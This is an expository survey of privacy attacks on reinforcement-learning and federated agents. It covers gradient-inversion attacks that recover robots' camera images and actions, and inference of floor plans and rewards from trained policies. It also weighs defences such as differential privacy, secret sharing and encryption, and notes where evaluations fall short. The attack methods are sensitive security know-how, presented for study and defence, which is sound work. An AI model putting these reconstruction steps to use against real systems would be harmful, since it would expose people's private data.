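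## Attack experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

In simulations, attackers have reconstructed a robot's observations and actions from the gradients it sent, and have inferred floor plans from trained policies. The gradient attacks work best on gradients computed from a single transition, but agents usually train on batches. Encrypting training messages does not stop the attacks on trained policies, because they don't use those messages.

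### A room from a single gradient

Li and colleagues tested two attacks on a household robot in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. The robot had to move to where an object detector would recognise a given object with more confidence. At each step it received a colour image, a depth image (which records distances) and four coordinates that marked the object's position in the picture. It then chose one of seven movements.

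In the robot's network, convolutional layers process the images, and fully connected layers combine the resulting features with the coordinates. Searching for all the inputs at once works badly, so QGI, the attack on deep Q-learning, goes step by step:

1. It reads the action from the last layer's bias gradient.
2. It searches for the inputs to the fully connected layers, including the four coordinates.
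3. It keeps the coordinates fixed and searches for the two images, with a penalty on speckled pictures.
4. It passes the recovered inputs through the fully connected layers to get the predicted Q-value, then uses the size of the gradient to work out how far this was from the target.

RGI, the attack on REINFORCE, first recovers the probability of each action. It then tries the actions one by one, keeps the one whose gradient has the same direction as the observed gradient, and calculates the return from the gradient's size. Finally, it searches for the images as QGI does.

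The researchers ran both attacks on 240 gradients, each from a single sample. The image scores are structural similarity.

| | QGI | RGI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 240 of 240 | 240 of 240 |
| Average error in the target Q-value or return | 0.7% | Less than 0.000001 |
| Colour image | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Depth image, robot with both cameras | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Depth image, robot with a depth camera only | 0.91 | 0.96 |

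In the colour images QGI recovered, the brightness of a typical pixel was off by about 9% of its range, and people could recognise the rooms. RGI's error was about 14%. Both attacks recovered depth images better when the robot had no colour camera, because there were fewer unknown values to recover. A hospital using only depth cameras to avoid recording faces would therefore leak the size and shape of its rooms more accurately.

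When Li and colleagues searched for the images and coordinates together instead of one after the other, the overlap between the true and recovered object positions fell from over 90% to under 10%.

These results come from an easy case for the attacker, because every gradient was computed from a single sample on a network that still had its initial weights. Later in training, Q-values move closer to their targets, so the gradients shrink and the same amount of noise hides more of them.

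### Using the earlier frames

Bhujel and colleagues attacked policies that had already learned to navigate in the same simulator. Their attack, TRACE, replaces the search with a large neural network that reads a robot's gradients in order and produces a picture and an action for each step. To train it, they ran the known policy in 108 simulated rooms and recorded about 127,000 eight-step sequences with their gradients. Training took almost 11 hours on six data-centre processors. They tested the attack in 12 other rooms.

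TRACE identified every action correctly and reconstructed each image in about 4.5 milliseconds, with a typical pixel error of about 12%. Much of its accuracy came from using earlier frames. A smaller version of the attack had an error of 23% when it used one gradient at a time, 12% with sequences of eight and 10% with sequences of 64. Against robots trained with A2C instead of PPO, sequences longer than eight improved accuracy only slightly.

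The researchers also ran two older search attacks, which took more than half a minute per picture and produced pixel errors above a third of the brightness range. Geiping and colleagues' method found only 32% of the actions, probably because it finds the label by looking for the negative entry in the last layer. In a policy gradient, the signs flip whenever an action turned out worse than expected. Neither comparison shows how well QGI or RGI would work on a trained policy, because the search attacks used a simplified loss that Li and colleagues had designed their method to avoid.

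TRACE is more accurate when the attacker has some recordings from the target building: its pixel error fell to about 6% after further training on half of the recordings from the test rooms. The error also depends on the robot's own network. When the robot used a small vision transformer, the error rose to 20%, but the attack still found 99% of the actions, so blurred images do not show that the robot's route is safe.

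### Ruling out impossible transitions

RGIA, an attack by He and Anle, targets federated agents that send the gradients of their value networks to a server. It uses gradient matching with penalties for implausible states, rewards and next states. In the experiments, three agents at a time trained on Atari video games, a car-racing game or simulated walking robots, learning from their actions, rewards and next states.

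The attacker estimated the average state and trained its model of the environment on 0.3% of the training data (up to about 3,000 of a million transitions). A robot that records one transition per second collects that many in 50 minutes. For the walking robot Walker2d, the attack recovered 77% of the actions without a model of the environment, 88% with one trained on 3,000 transitions, and 91% with one trained on the full million. A model trained on 500 transitions didn't help, and using an average state estimated from 500 gave worse results than using no average.

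The penalties helped least where the gradient already determined the data. In the game Pong, the attack reproduced the screen with an error of about 1% without the state penalty and half that with it. Recovering rewards depended more on outside knowledge, because more than one reward can fit the same gradient. Penalising rewards outside the possible range cut the average reward error in Pong from 0.33 to 0.08.

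He and Anle also started the search from ten random points per gradient to see whether it kept arriving at the same state. They write that the penalties reduced the average distance between the answers by more than 60%, but their own figures show a reduction of 62% for the game Breakout and only 19% for the simulated four-legged robot Ant. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence of accuracy here, since a penalty that pulls every answer towards the average state would bring them closer together even if they were wrong.

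### Batches and averaged steps

Agents that learn from a replay buffer send gradients computed on batches of transitions. He and Anle tested the attack on trained Q-networks with batches of up to ten transitions. In Pong, the average squared error in the recovered state rose from 0.000008 for one transition to 0.001 for five and 0.044 for ten. With more than three transitions, the attack often produced little but noise. The averages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because most of a Pong screen is plain background and the ball covers only a few pixels.

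Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was much easier to attack. Its state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of an image. The error was still only 0.00008 with five transitions and 0.0003 with ten, though the search took 91 seconds instead of 17. An agent that learns drug doses from a few vital signs would resemble Hopper more than Pong, so a small batch would protect its patients' data poorly. The study did not test batches of 32 or more, which are common in deep Q-learning.

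Bhujel and colleagues averaged the gradients of four or eight consecutive steps and trained new versions of TRACE on the averages. Averaging hid the order of the robot's actions, so these versions estimated how often it took each one. The researchers scored the estimates by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a completely wrong one. Over four steps, TRACE scored 0.30, against 0.43 for guessing that all five actions were equally common. Over eight steps, it scored 0.27 against 0.30, so it had little advantage left. It still rebuilt the last picture in each group of steps, with an error of about 14% for four steps and 16% for eight.

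PPO, the algorithm that trained these robots, normally shuffles the steps and goes through them several times before an agent sends anything. This would remove much of the order that TRACE relies on, but the experiments left out both the shuffling and the repeated passes.

### What noise costs the agents

He and Anle added Gaussian noise to the gradients and measured how it affected the attack and the agents' returns. The table gives the results for two of their three walking robots.

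| Variance of the noise | Hopper: actions recovered | Hopper: return | Walker2d: actions recovered | Walker2d: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 81% | 95.5 | 84% | 108.7 |
| 0.0001 | 78% | 90.5 | 80% | 101.7 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 73.5 | 71% | 89.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 35.0 | 13% | 42.6 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 20.3 | 9% | 34.5 |

No setting in the table both stopped the attack and left a useful policy. For Hopper, a variance of 0.001 reduced the return by 23% compared with the lowest noise level and still left 63% of the actions exposed. A variance of 0.01 reduced the return by 63%. The standard deviation more than triples between these two settings, so a better compromise may lie between them. Laplace noise of the same variance gave nearly the same results.

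The noise degrades learning more when there are so few agents, because averaging the gradients of three agents reduces independent noise by a factor of only 1.7.

The percentages of recovered actions also need some caution. An action in these tasks is a set of continuous forces on the joints, and He and Anle do not say how close a reconstructed force must be to the true one to count as correct.

The paper describes the noise as a differential-privacy defence but reports neither a clipping length nor a privacy budget. Without clipping, one transition with an unusually large error can produce a gradient of any length, so no fixed amount of noise hides every possible transition. The variances in the table therefore don't correspond to any value of $\varepsilon$. If the agents had clipped each single-transition gradient to length 1, a variance of 0.01 would mean a noise multiplier of 0.1, compared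 with 4 in the worked example by Abadi and colleagues.

The amount of noise is a poor measure of protection if the length of the gradient is unknown. With a noise variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), RGIA recovered 10% of Hopper's actions, but TRACE still recovered 60% of the actions of a robot trained with PPO.

Bhujel and colleagues also tested defences without a privacy guarantee. On PPO, neither removing 90% of the gradient's entries nor rounding to 8 bits had much effect on TRACE. Rounding to 4 bits cut the share of actions TRACE inferred correctly to 38%. Such rounding also hurt learning in tests by He and Anle, whose Pong agents scored 4.3 points with 8 bits and −17.4 with 4 bits (the maximum is 21).

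DP-SGD, which clips each gradient before adding noise, reduced TRACE's accuracy on PPO actions to about 20%, the same as guessing among five. The result was almost the same at $\varepsilon = 1$, 5 and 10. However, Bhujel and colleagues trained the attacker only on clean gradients and applied it unchanged to the noisy ones. An attacker who knows about the defence would train on clipped and noisy gradients, and might do better at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the guarantee is weak. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how well the robots navigated after training with this noise.

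### An unclear test of encryption

He and Anle write in the main text that homomorphic encryption does not defend perfectly against RGIA, but conclude in the appendix that it defends effectively without lowering the agents' returns. Their results support the appendix. With encryption, the error in the recovered state was 0.56 for Pong and 0.79 for Hopper, thousands of times higher than for a single unprotected transition. The agents' returns with encryption were 20.3 for Pong and 93.7 for Hopper.

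The paper describes the scheme only as lightweight and says it encrypts gradients "via additive operations" before the agents upload them. The attack apparently tried to match the encrypted values as if they were a gradient. This can't work against proper homomorphic encryption, because a ciphertext has no useful numerical resemblance to the number it encrypts.

The experiment confirms that an attacker without the key can't invert the gradient, which already follows from the theory. It doesn't test the more important case, in which an attacker who reads uploads at the central server also has the key.

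### Floor plans from a finished policy

A robot's policy can reveal where the robot trained even if nobody intercepts its messages. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a small grid with obstacles, then removed the obstacles. The agent still took the detour it had learned around them. It had memorised a route through the original map instead of learning to avoid obstacles in general.

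They turned this into an attack on 20 random floor plans of 7 by 7 squares. The robot sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker couldn't see the policy's parameters but could ask it what it would do in any situation, and also knew the reward function and some rules of architecture, such as that walls are one square thick and that all open squares connect. The attack then proceeded as follows:

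1. Generate a set of random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Train an agent on each plan and compare its choices with those of the target policy.
3. Keep the plans whose agents agree with the target most often.
4. Combine pairs of good plans, flip a few squares at random, and repeat from step 2.

This *genetic algorithm* classified 90% of the squares correctly when the target was trained with deep Q-learning and 96% when it was trained with a policy-gradient method, or about five and two errors in 49 squares. Policy-gradient agents leaked more because the attacker saw the probability of every action, not just the preferred one. Random search, which generated random plans and kept the one that best matched the policy, classified 61% and 69% correctly, respectively, and took slightly longer.

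In another test, the attacker had a list of possible training environments and had to pick the right one. The candidates differed in features such as the robot's weight or the friction of the road. Pan and colleagues trained several policies of their own in every candidate environment, tested each policy in all of them, and taught a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of rewards. The classifier then identified the training environment of policies it had not seen:

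| Task | Candidates | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81% | 17% |
| Half-Cheetah | 6 | 82% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | 9 | 89% | 11% |
| Car racing (TORCS) | 5 | 94% | 20% |

Both attacks depend on the policy behaving differently in the environments it was trained in than in others. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work well in many environments would leak less, but didn't test this as a defence. For the same reason, a policy that three hospitals trained together might be harder to trace to any one floor plan.

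### Membership of a recorded run

Pan and colleagues considered membership inference inapplicable to reinforcement learning, because their agents gathered data as they went and had no fixed training set. Many robots now learn from stored recordings, so membership inference can apply to them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies it for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It defines the attack for single steps and for whole trajectories, and counts a trajectory as a member if at least a chosen share of its steps, such as 80%, were in the training data.

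With a threshold of 100%, an attacker learns from a positive answer that the developers used the entire run, for example a delivery to a particular patient's room, but with a low threshold the attacker may learn only that they used some stretch of the corridor.

### Rewards from policies trained with noise

Differential privacy during training also covers the finished policy, but it may not protect what a hospital wants to keep secret. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Husain and colleagues (2022) tested whether an adversary could recover a reward function from policies trained this way. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Their adversary knew the environment and the policy, and looked for rewards under which the policy's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, preferring small rewards among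 the many possible answers.

The tests covered 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers trained eight private algorithms at privacy budgets from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 10, as well as versions without privacy noise. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the distance between the true and reconstructed rewards.

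The distance between the original and reconstructed rewards showed no clear trend as the privacy budget changed. Even a budget of 0.1 did not make the reconstruction consistently worse than using no noise. Prakash and colleagues conclude that privacy protection for the policy does not carry over to the reward.

The flat result may also be because the attack is weak even against policies without noise. A robot might take the shortest route to a goal because the goal is worth a point or because every other square carries a small penalty, and an attacker can't tell which from the route. One example reconstruction clearly showed a bar of obstacles, but another marked dead ends as rewarding. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the budget. Deep Q-learning protected the rewards best, and value iteration, which computes the values directly from the known environment, protected them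 worst, although their policies earned similar returns.

Both explanations are consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy. The study's definition of privacy applies to pairs of reward functions that are at most 1 apart in Euclidean distance. For reward functions that are 10 apart, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$ when $\delta = 0$. To reach the goal, a policy also has to depend on where the goal is, so a useful policy always reveals something about its rewards.

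## Experiments with protected multi-agent training

Noise or secrecy that hides an agent's experience from an attacker also hides it from teammates who could use it. Several research groups have trained teams of simulated agents under such protection and measured how much worse the teams perform. None of these experiments includes an inference attack on the protected agents, so the evidence for what the protection prevents comes from proofs, which often cover less than the quoted privacy budgets suggest.

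### Three layers on one StarCraft battle

Gohari and colleagues add the defences to a value decomposition network (VDN) one at a time, which shows how much each one reduces performance. Their system, PE-VDN, plays a small StarCraft II battle in which three agents fight three pre-trained opponents. The researchers trained it for about 400,000 steps and tracked the share of battles won.

In the simplest version, the agents openly send each other one number per step, $m_i$, and keep everything else private. Since this gives the same gradients as central training, they won about as often as agents trained with ordinary VDN. Agents that shared nothing and each treated the team reward as their own (independent Q-learning) won less often, so exchanging one number per step helped in this task.

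The next version hides these numbers with secret sharing. The only new inaccuracy comes from rounding to five decimal places, which changes the sum of three numbers by less than 0.00003. The win rate again stayed about the same. The main drawback is the extra communication, since three agents send nine numbers per step instead of three, and ten agents would send 100 instead of ten.

The full version adds noise with DP-SGD. Each agent averages its gradients over an episode (one battle) before clipping them. At $\varepsilon = 2.90$ and $\delta = 0.00049$, the agents reached 80% of ordinary VDN's win rate.

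To get that result, Gohari and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent with momentum, raised the learning rate tenfold and added a technique they call anchoring. Whenever the win rate in a periodic test passes a threshold, the agents save their parameters as an anchor and raise the threshold. Training then penalises them for moving away from the anchor. The current model's win rate remained volatile, so a team that stopped training at an arbitrary moment could do worse than its anchor. Test battles can be run freely in a simulator, but hospital robots would have to test on real deliveries, which the privacy budget doesn't cover.

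### Why old experience stops costing privacy

Abadi and colleagues analysed DP-SGD for a fixed dataset, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent keeps adding episodes to its replay buffer and discarding the oldest ones. If the buffer holds three episodes and the agent updates its network after each new one, the updates use episodes 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, then 4 to 6. Episode 3 is used in three updates and then discarded. It still influences the network's parameters, but these already contain noise, so processing them further causes no additional privacy loss for that episode.

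Gohari and colleagues combine this observation with a 2022 theorem by Josh Smith and colleagues about overlapping datasets. They prove that, once the buffer is full, all of training needs no larger a privacy budget than a number of updates equal to the number of episodes the buffer holds. If the buffer holds 1,000 episodes and training takes 9,000 updates, the budget under the square-root rule is a third of what it would be if every update were counted.

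In an extended version of the paper, Gohari and colleagues state the theorem differently. The agents carry out each update only with probability $1/k$, and the theorem divides the budget of a full buffer by $k$. That reduction seems too large, because anyone who sees the successive networks knows which updates took place. If $k$ is 4, about a quarter of the updates happen, and by the square-root rule that halves the budget rather than quartering it. Both versions report the same 2.90, but the two formulas agree only if $k$ is 1.

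The value of $\delta$ is also high. Gohari and colleagues quote a guideline that $\delta$ should be below $1/n^{1.1}$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Their value of 0.00049 meets this guideline for 1,000 episodes. But if a battle lasts 100 steps on average, 400,000 steps contain 4,000 battles, and $\delta$ should be below 0.00011.

### Whom PE-VDN's noise protects against

The guarantee covers one episode in one agent's buffer. Leaving $\delta$ aside, an outsider who starts from even odds that the agent trained on a certain episode can become at most 95% certain by examining that agent's finished network or watching its actions. An outsider with all three networks has three noisy results from the same battle, and adding their privacy budgets gives a total of 8.7.

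Teammates can learn more than outsiders. The agents add noise to their gradients only after computing the exact sum of their numbers $m_i$, so differential privacy doesn't limit what a teammate who knows the others' networks can infer from that sum. The agents also broadcast which episodes go into each batch. The figure of 2.90 is valid only for an adversary who doesn't know this selection, so it is too low for a teammate.

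Each agent could close this gap by adding noise to $m_i$ before splitting it into shares. The noise would disturb every gradient in the team, and the StarCraft experiments don't show how many more battles the team would lose as a result.

### Messages that make room for their own noise

DPMAC, a method by Zhao and colleagues, protects the messages that agents send each other while they act. A neural network takes an agent's observation and action and produces the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. The agent draws its message from this distribution and then adds the privacy noise. In most other systems where agents communicate, the network turns the observation and action into one fixed message.

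The variances of the two random parts add up, so the sender can learn to reduce its own variance when the privacy noise grows. If the most useful messages have a variance of 1 and the privacy noise has a variance of 0.6, the sender can choose 0.4 and lose nothing. If the privacy noise has a variance of 4, the message is too noisy whatever the sender does. The recipient's network trains together with the sender's, so it can also learn to allow for the noise.

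Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC on three simulated tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents must reach their landmarks without colliding. In the communication task, each agent must reach a target whose location only another agent knows. In predator–prey, three agents chase two faster prey. They compared DPMAC with TarMAC and I2C, two other methods for learning messages, which received noise of the same variance, and with MADDPG, whose agents don't communicate. Each result is an average over five runs of a million steps, with $\delta = 0.0001$.

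Without noise, DPMAC was clearly the best method on the communication task and about level with TarMAC and I2C on the other two. Noise hurt TarMAC and I2C badly, and DPMAC much less. At $\varepsilon = 1$, I2C failed on all three tasks and TarMAC fell below MADDPG on predator–prey. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both generally did worse than MADDPG, so their agents would have done better without communicating. The table compares DPMAC with MADDPG.

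| Budget | What it covers | Navigation | Communication task | Predator–prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | One step | Better | Similar | Better |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | One step | Better | Similar | Better |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | One episode | Better | Similar | Better |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | One episode | Better | Similar | Worse |

Zhao and colleagues plot only DPMAC at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It still did well on navigation and the communication task. On predator–prey, it got clearly worse when the privacy budget covered one step and learned almost nothing when the budget covered one episode.

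The communication task is the most informative because its agents depend on what their teammates know. DPMAC clearly led on this task without noise, but with noise it no longer outperformed agents that never communicate.

### What DPMAC's budget covers

The budget in the main experiments covers the messages an agent sends in a single step. A target stays in place for a whole episode, so a recipient can combine many messages about it, each with fresh noise. To cover an episode, Zhao and colleagues multiply the noise variance by the number of steps. In predator–prey, with 40 steps per episode, this makes the standard deviation 6.3 times as large.

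Neither budget covers all of training. The agents update their networks on raw experience, without clipping or noise, so a transition can influence messages in later episodes through the network's parameters. The theorem doesn't cover that influence. Gradients also flow back from each recipient to the senders and depend on the recipient's own observations. DPMAC is based on MADDPG, which uses a central critic that takes in every agent's observations and actions, so whoever runs the training sees all of them.

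DPMAC therefore suits a team that trains in a simulator and later exchanges messages about real patients. The networks are fixed by then, as the theorem requires, and the agents share no gradients.

Even then, the noise may be too small. The theorem requires less noise because it assumes that each message depends on a random sample of the agent's transitions. In the pseudocode, however, the sender computes the message from the current observation and action. If the experiments did the same, the current transition was always in the sample, and at a nominal sampling rate of 10%, the noise would need about 14 times the variance.

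Zhao and colleagues also study agents that choose their own level of privacy. They return to the binary-sums game, this time with two agents. Each agent decides how often to replace its bit with a coin flip, and weighs the accuracy of the team's answer against its own privacy. In their model, each agent's best choice $p_n$ depends on the other's:

$$p_n = \frac{C_n}{B_n} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $C_n$ is the value the agent puts on privacy and $B_n$ the value it puts on accuracy. The researchers prove that an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of choices that neither agent wants to change, but it may be unfair. If the ratio is 0.8 for both agents, both choosing 0.4 is an equilibrium, but so is one choosing 0.8 and the other 0. If the ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, the only equilibrium is for the agent that cares more about privacy to add all the noise while the other always reports its bit truthfully.

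### Rankings instead of rewards

Changing what agents send can also protect them. In 2008, Jun Sakuma and colleagues built encrypted versions of Q-learning for small problems. In 2019, Hankz Hankui Zhuo and colleagues made federated agents send encrypted Q-values with Gaussian noise. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2024) presents PPDAC, a method in which each agent has a private reward but also aims to help the others. The agents share only which of two periods they preferred.

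Suppose a server asks the three delivery robots to compare steps 100–109 with steps 300–309. The south robot scores each period by adding its own stored rewards to its critic's estimate of how good its situation was at the end. If the scores are 2.3 and 1.1, it answers that it preferred the earlier period. If they differ by no more than a threshold (0.25 in the experiments), it answers that it has no preference. It never sends a reward, an observation or an action.

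Each robot then trains a small network to predict its teammates' average preference from its own observations and actions. The network's output serves as a second reward, weighted half as much as the robot's own. Doubling that weight to 1 made little difference in one test, but raising it to 2 sharply reduced the team's total return.

To protect the rankings, a robot can use randomised response with three possible answers, giving a random one with probability $\zeta$. The budget for each ranking is

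$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{3 - 2\zeta}{\zeta}$$

which is 2.6 at $\zeta = 0.2$, 1.7 at 0.4 and 0.56 at 0.8. At the highest of these noise levels, the answer is truthful only 47% of the time.

Ahmed and Ghasemi compared PPDAC with independent training and with SEAC, a method whose agents share their experience openly. They ran each setting three times. In their coin-gathering game, each agent is in a separate room and pulls levers that affect the other rooms. In one version with two agents, the levers do nothing in the agent's own room. One lever always puts a coin in the other agent's room, and the second always puts a bomb there. Independent agents and SEAC agents earned little because their own rewards did not depend on which lever they pulled. PPDAC earned far more, and even at $\zeta = 0.8$ its return was only slightly lower than without noise.

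A version with three agents included a lever that always produces a coin for the agent who pulls it and puts a bomb in each of the other rooms 90% of the time. PPDAC again earned the most, and SEAC did worse than independent training.

In level-based foraging, agents collect food items that may take several agents to lift. When every item needed both agents, PPDAC and SEAC collected nearly all the food and independent agents collected less. In the other three foraging settings, independent agents did as well as PPDAC by the end, so those settings can't show how much cooperation helps or how much privacy protection reduces performance.

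The noise appears to do little harm to performance in these tests, but the privacy budget covers only a single ranking. A hundred rankings at $\zeta = 0.8$ add up to $\varepsilon = 56$ by simple addition. The proof also assumes that agents can't see each other's surroundings, which isn't true in the foraging game. Ahmed and Ghasemi warn that when observations overlap, an attacker could deduce rewards from many rankings of similar situations, and they suggest a form of randomised response that can withstand repeated queries.

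PPDAC also leaks some information by design, because it relies on agents learning from the rankings which of their actions the others like. With only two agents, the second reward is an estimate of what the other agent values. A hospital that wants to hide how much more it cares about blood samples than linen would gradually reveal this to its partners.

### False advice under cover of noise

Agents can also learn faster by asking each other for advice, such as the Q-values for a situation that a teammate has met before. *BRNES* (Hossain, La and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme for sharing such experience among robots that can't fully trust each other. The scheme is meant to counter advisors who give false advice and agents who ask for advice repeatedly to infer an advisor's private information. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023), BRNES protects the advisors with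 a form of randomised response, and the recipient combines the advice with its own estimate using fixed weights.

Hossain and La argue that privacy noise can hide false advice. Suppose a recipient rejects any Q-value that differs by more than 2 from what it has seen before. If honest advisors add Laplace noise with a scale of 1.15, the noise alone exceeds 2 in either direction about 18% of the time. To avoid losing that much honest advice, the recipient has to accept larger deviations. A malicious advisor can then disguise a lie as ordinary noise and make a bad action look better than a good one.

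The recipient could average many replies from the same advisor to cancel out honestly added noise and leave any constant lie. But this would also reveal an honest advisor's true Q-value, which the noise was supposed to hide.

In the tests, agents crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles, and every advisor's noise was set to $\varepsilon = 1$. The table shows the results for ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid.

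| Share of malicious agents | Steps to the goal after 5,000 episodes | Episodes to reach the best reward | Episodes until the Q-values settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.4 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

The table shows that false advice does harm, but not how much the noise contributed. All the runs included noise, and Hossain and La report none with malicious advisors and no noise. Their detector could hardly have caught anyone, because they list its thresholds as 100 without noise and 100,000 with it, while all advice has to lie within the range of the rewards, −1.5 to 10. The evidence that false advice goes undetected comes from a separate test on 100 random numbers, where the attack increased the error without increasing the number of outliers.

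The privacy in these runs was also weaker than the budget suggests. In the paper's text, the noise scale is at least the range of the values divided by $\varepsilon$, which is 11.5 here, but the algorithm multiplies this by the learning rate of 0.1, reducing it to 1.15. For two Q-values at opposite ends of the range, a scale of 1.15 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 10$.

BRNES, from the same group, addresses both false advice and inference, but it hasn't been tested against this attack. Hossain and La ran the attack on a framework modelled on BRNES that uses Laplace noise instead of randomised response.

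Secret sharing makes a dishonest agent even harder to identify, because its teammates in PE-VDN see only the sum of the numbers $m_i$. However, clipping limits how far a false number in one episode can shift a teammate's update.

### Noise that serves learning as well

Noise doesn't always reduce a team's performance. On predator–prey, DPMAC did better with a privacy budget of 0.1 or 1 per step than with no privacy noise. In the coin-gathering game with three agents, PPDAC earned the most at $\zeta = 0.4$. Ahmed and Ghasemi suggest that this could be chance or that the noise kept the agents from fitting the rankings too closely. Each setting had only three runs, so chance is a serious possibility.

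Many learning algorithms deliberately add randomness so that the learner tries new actions. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the noise one such algorithm adds to its value estimates also protects the privacy of the people whose data it uses. A designer who needs the noise for exploration may therefore get some privacy without adding separate noise.

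The result is for a single learner that serves many users, and it uses joint differential privacy. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* explains that joint differential privacy protects a user even if all the others collude, provided the user doesn't disclose the actions the learner prescribed. Delivery robots can't meet that condition, because anyone in the corridor can see where they go.

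### Training language-model agents to disclose less

*PrivAct* (2026) describes training teams of language-model agents by rewarding them for withholding information that is private in context. The reward for the final result passes back to the agents that supplied the information, so an agent early in the chain also learns from a leak at the end. The training reduced the leakage rate by 12.32%, and the agents remained about as helpful.

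This kind of training does not guarantee protection against an attacker who looks for other signs of the data, and it may not protect agents that exchange internal states instead of text. In tests by Asif and colleagues, similar training barely reduced what a decoder could reconstruct from shared caches.

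## Tests under realistic conditions and evidence from deployed systems

Many of the attacks described so far worked on small networks, single gradients or untrained models. On today's image networks, an honest-but-curious server usually recovers little, even from the gradient of one photograph. Text is easier to recover, and attacks on it have kept working with larger batches and after many local steps. Google keeps users' data on their devices when it trains the language models for its phone keyboard, and it also adds noise with a published privacy budget.

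### One photograph and a modern network

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested an honest-but-curious server under conditions that strongly favoured the attack. The server received the gradient of one image after one local step and knew the image's label. It then used gradient matching to try to reconstruct the image, without a generative model to fill in details.

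The researchers attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack recovered a partial picture with recognisable shapes only from Swin-T, a vision transformer. It recovered faint traces of colour from SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T, and almost nothing from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. When the client used two images instead of one, the attack on Swin-T also failed, and the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original fell from 0.39 to 0.11. This score is a crude guide, because the ConvNeXt-T reconstruction reached 0.34 without showing a recognisable object. The researchers therefore also judged the pictures by eye.

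The attack's success depends heavily on *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread. In training mode, a client computes these from its current batch, so the rescaling depends on the pictures the attacker is trying to recover, which makes them harder to find. In inference mode, the client uses stored averages instead. An ordinary ResNet-18 resisted the attack in training mode but was vulnerable in inference mode. A variant that normalises before each convolution, rather than after, was vulnerable even in training mode, with batches of 16 small images.

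Clients often send the stored averages along with their update, and the server can use them to calculate the average of the client's batch. A new stored average is usually 90% the old one and 10% the batch's own, so if it moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's average was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. Using these exact averages raised the similarity between the originals and the pictures reconstructed from the vulnerable ResNet-18 from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are close to zero, so the claim that this attack succeeded rests on visual inspection.

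The hospitals' obstacle detector is an object detector, a type of network that Valadi and colleagues were the first to test against data inference attacks. Three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) all resisted the attacks in training mode. In inference mode, which clients wouldn't normally use for training, the attacks recovered faint structure from YOLOv8-nano.

To find out why attacks failed, the researchers moved step by step from random noise to the true picture. At each step they checked whether any of ten random moves of the same length improved the gradient match more than the move towards the true picture. For the detectors in training mode, a random move did better 88% to 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise has nothing to guide it. For versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, the move towards the true picture nearly always did better,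 yet the attack still failed.

Valadi and colleagues take both kinds of failure as evidence that the gradients contain too little usable information. That is plausible for gradient matching, but a method that makes better use of the gradient's structure might still recover the picture, since the gradient of ViT-B/16 has about 86 million entries and the picture only about 150,000 numbers.

The study also used only one target image per setting, and the researchers chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. When they adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to small images, the attack reconstructed the pictures accurately. They warn that common medical-imaging networks, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the vulnerable cases. The same caution applies to reinforcement learning agents, which often use small convolutional networks. The results therefore give little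 reason to think the robots' route-planning gradients are safe, which Li and colleagues and Bhujel and colleagues attacked with some success.

### Larger batches and several local steps

Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack on ResNet-18, using 64 images from each of four datasets. For gradient matching, they used the method of Geiping and colleagues, which recovered less as batch size, image resolution and network depth grew. A single image was harder to recover from the deeper ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from ResNet-18. Trained networks also leaked less than untrained ones, because different images produce more similar gradients once a network has learned to classify them.

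Images with the same label are harder for an attacker to separate. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 pictures, the typical pixel error in the reconstructed images was 8% of the brightness range when all the labels differed and 20% when all four were the same. A hospital whose photographs mostly show beds would therefore get some unintended protection.

Guo and colleagues also let clients train for one, two or five passes over their data before sending an update. When the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, it could simulate the training, and its reconstructions had a pixel error of 17% to 27%. When it treated the whole update as a single gradient, the error was 26% to 30%. In federated learning the server usually sets these parameters, so the attacker that knows them is the realistic one.

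They conclude that FedAvg itself resists gradient matching. Their figures support this for the images tested but don't show that more local training gives more protection. With batches of 16 and an informed attacker, the error was 19% after one pass and 18% after five. An attacker who simulates the training avoids part of the mismatch that Ghosh and Bhattacharya measured.

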